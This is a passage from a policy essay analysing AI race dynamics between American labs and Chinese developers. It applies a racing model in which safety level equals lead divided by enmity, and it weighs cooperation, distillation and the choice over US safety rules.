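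Limited release has probably helped defence more than it has helped competitors catch up. OpenAI caught up without access, and Google didn't overtake anyone despite having it. The benefit was unequal and lasted only months.

### The contest with China

Cooperation between American companies may ease the race between them but worsen the race with China. The 2013 formula helps show when that trade-off is worthwhile if each rival has its own level of enmity, a refinement that Armstrong and colleagues mention but do not work out. The leader then calculates *s* = *Δ*/*e* for each rival and uses the lowest result.

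Suppose complete precautions take ten months. An American rival is one month behind the leader, with enmity of 0.5, and a Chinese developer is five months behind, with enmity of 1. The American rival limits the leader's safety level to 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. The Chinese developer alone would limit it to 0.5. If cooperation lowers the American rival's enmity to 0.1, that rival no longer limits the leader, and the safety level rises to 0.5. If the companies also slow copying, so that the Chinese developer falls seven months behind, the safety level rises to 0.7.

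But the companies' cooperation might have made the Chinese developer more hostile. If its enmity was only 0.6 before they cooperated, that lower enmity would have allowed a safety level of 0.83. American cooperation would still have raised the level from 0.2 to 0.5, but the gain would have been smaller than it could have been.

The catch-up times suggest that American developers are still each other's closest rivals, with OpenAI weeks behind Anthropic in April and Moonshot four to five months behind by the autumn. Cooperation among the Americans can therefore help a good deal now. It would help less if Chinese developers were only a few weeks behind, because no agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI could then give either of them time to be careful.

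There is plenty of evidence that a common opponent helps unite these companies. They agreed to share information about Chinese copying while their lawyers were still nervous about cooperating on other things. The Schiff–Banks bill protects cooperation against four named countries, starting with China. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that the US mainly needs to avoid wasting its advantage and making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

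*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines a racing country as one whose main aim is to reach artificial general intelligence before anyone else. Such a country's two priorities are to avoid rules that would slow its own developers and to slow its competitors. The campaign against distillation fits the second priority. Amodei's call to pace the frontier goes against the first, as does every delay that OpenAI has imposed on itself. The companies' position is therefore mixed, since they want to hold China back partly so that they can be more careful. The paper argues that racing is a poor strategy even for a country that cares only about its own interests.

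It is uncertain whether holding China back would lead to more care, because a company can use a lead either to be more cautious or to get further ahead. American companies had a larger lead in 2025, at least in hacking, and did not use it to slow down. American private investment in AI that year was also 23 times China's, at $285.9 billion compared with $12.4 billion, according to figures relayed by TrendForce, although Chinese government funds make the true difference smaller.

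A shrinking lead has made the political argument harder. In June, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away. Officials told Axios that Chinese and Japanese models had narrowed the gap more, and faster, than the agencies expected. GLM-5.2 appeared the same week, raising questions about how quickly China was advancing, while disputes in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk slowed preparations, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

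After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios said the American government had to choose between tougher safety rules, which could slow American companies as China sped up, and looser rules, which could let dangerous abilities out sooner. Banning Chinese models in the United States would protect American companies' sales there but leave customers abroad to Moonshot and its peers. The choice over safety rules is less stark than Axios suggests. If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, slower American releases would slow them too. If they don't, rules against copying will not preserve the American lead for long, and safety will depend more on what Chinese companies are willing to do themselves.

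Askell and colleagues thought it especially important to avoid misunderstandings between countries, because rivals who wrongly believe they share no concerns will not try to cooperate. American companies have given Chinese ones some grounds for that belief. Chinese developers appear in most of these arrangements only as the threat, and if they conclude that American talk of safety is meant to hold them back, they will have less reason to respond to a genuine warning.
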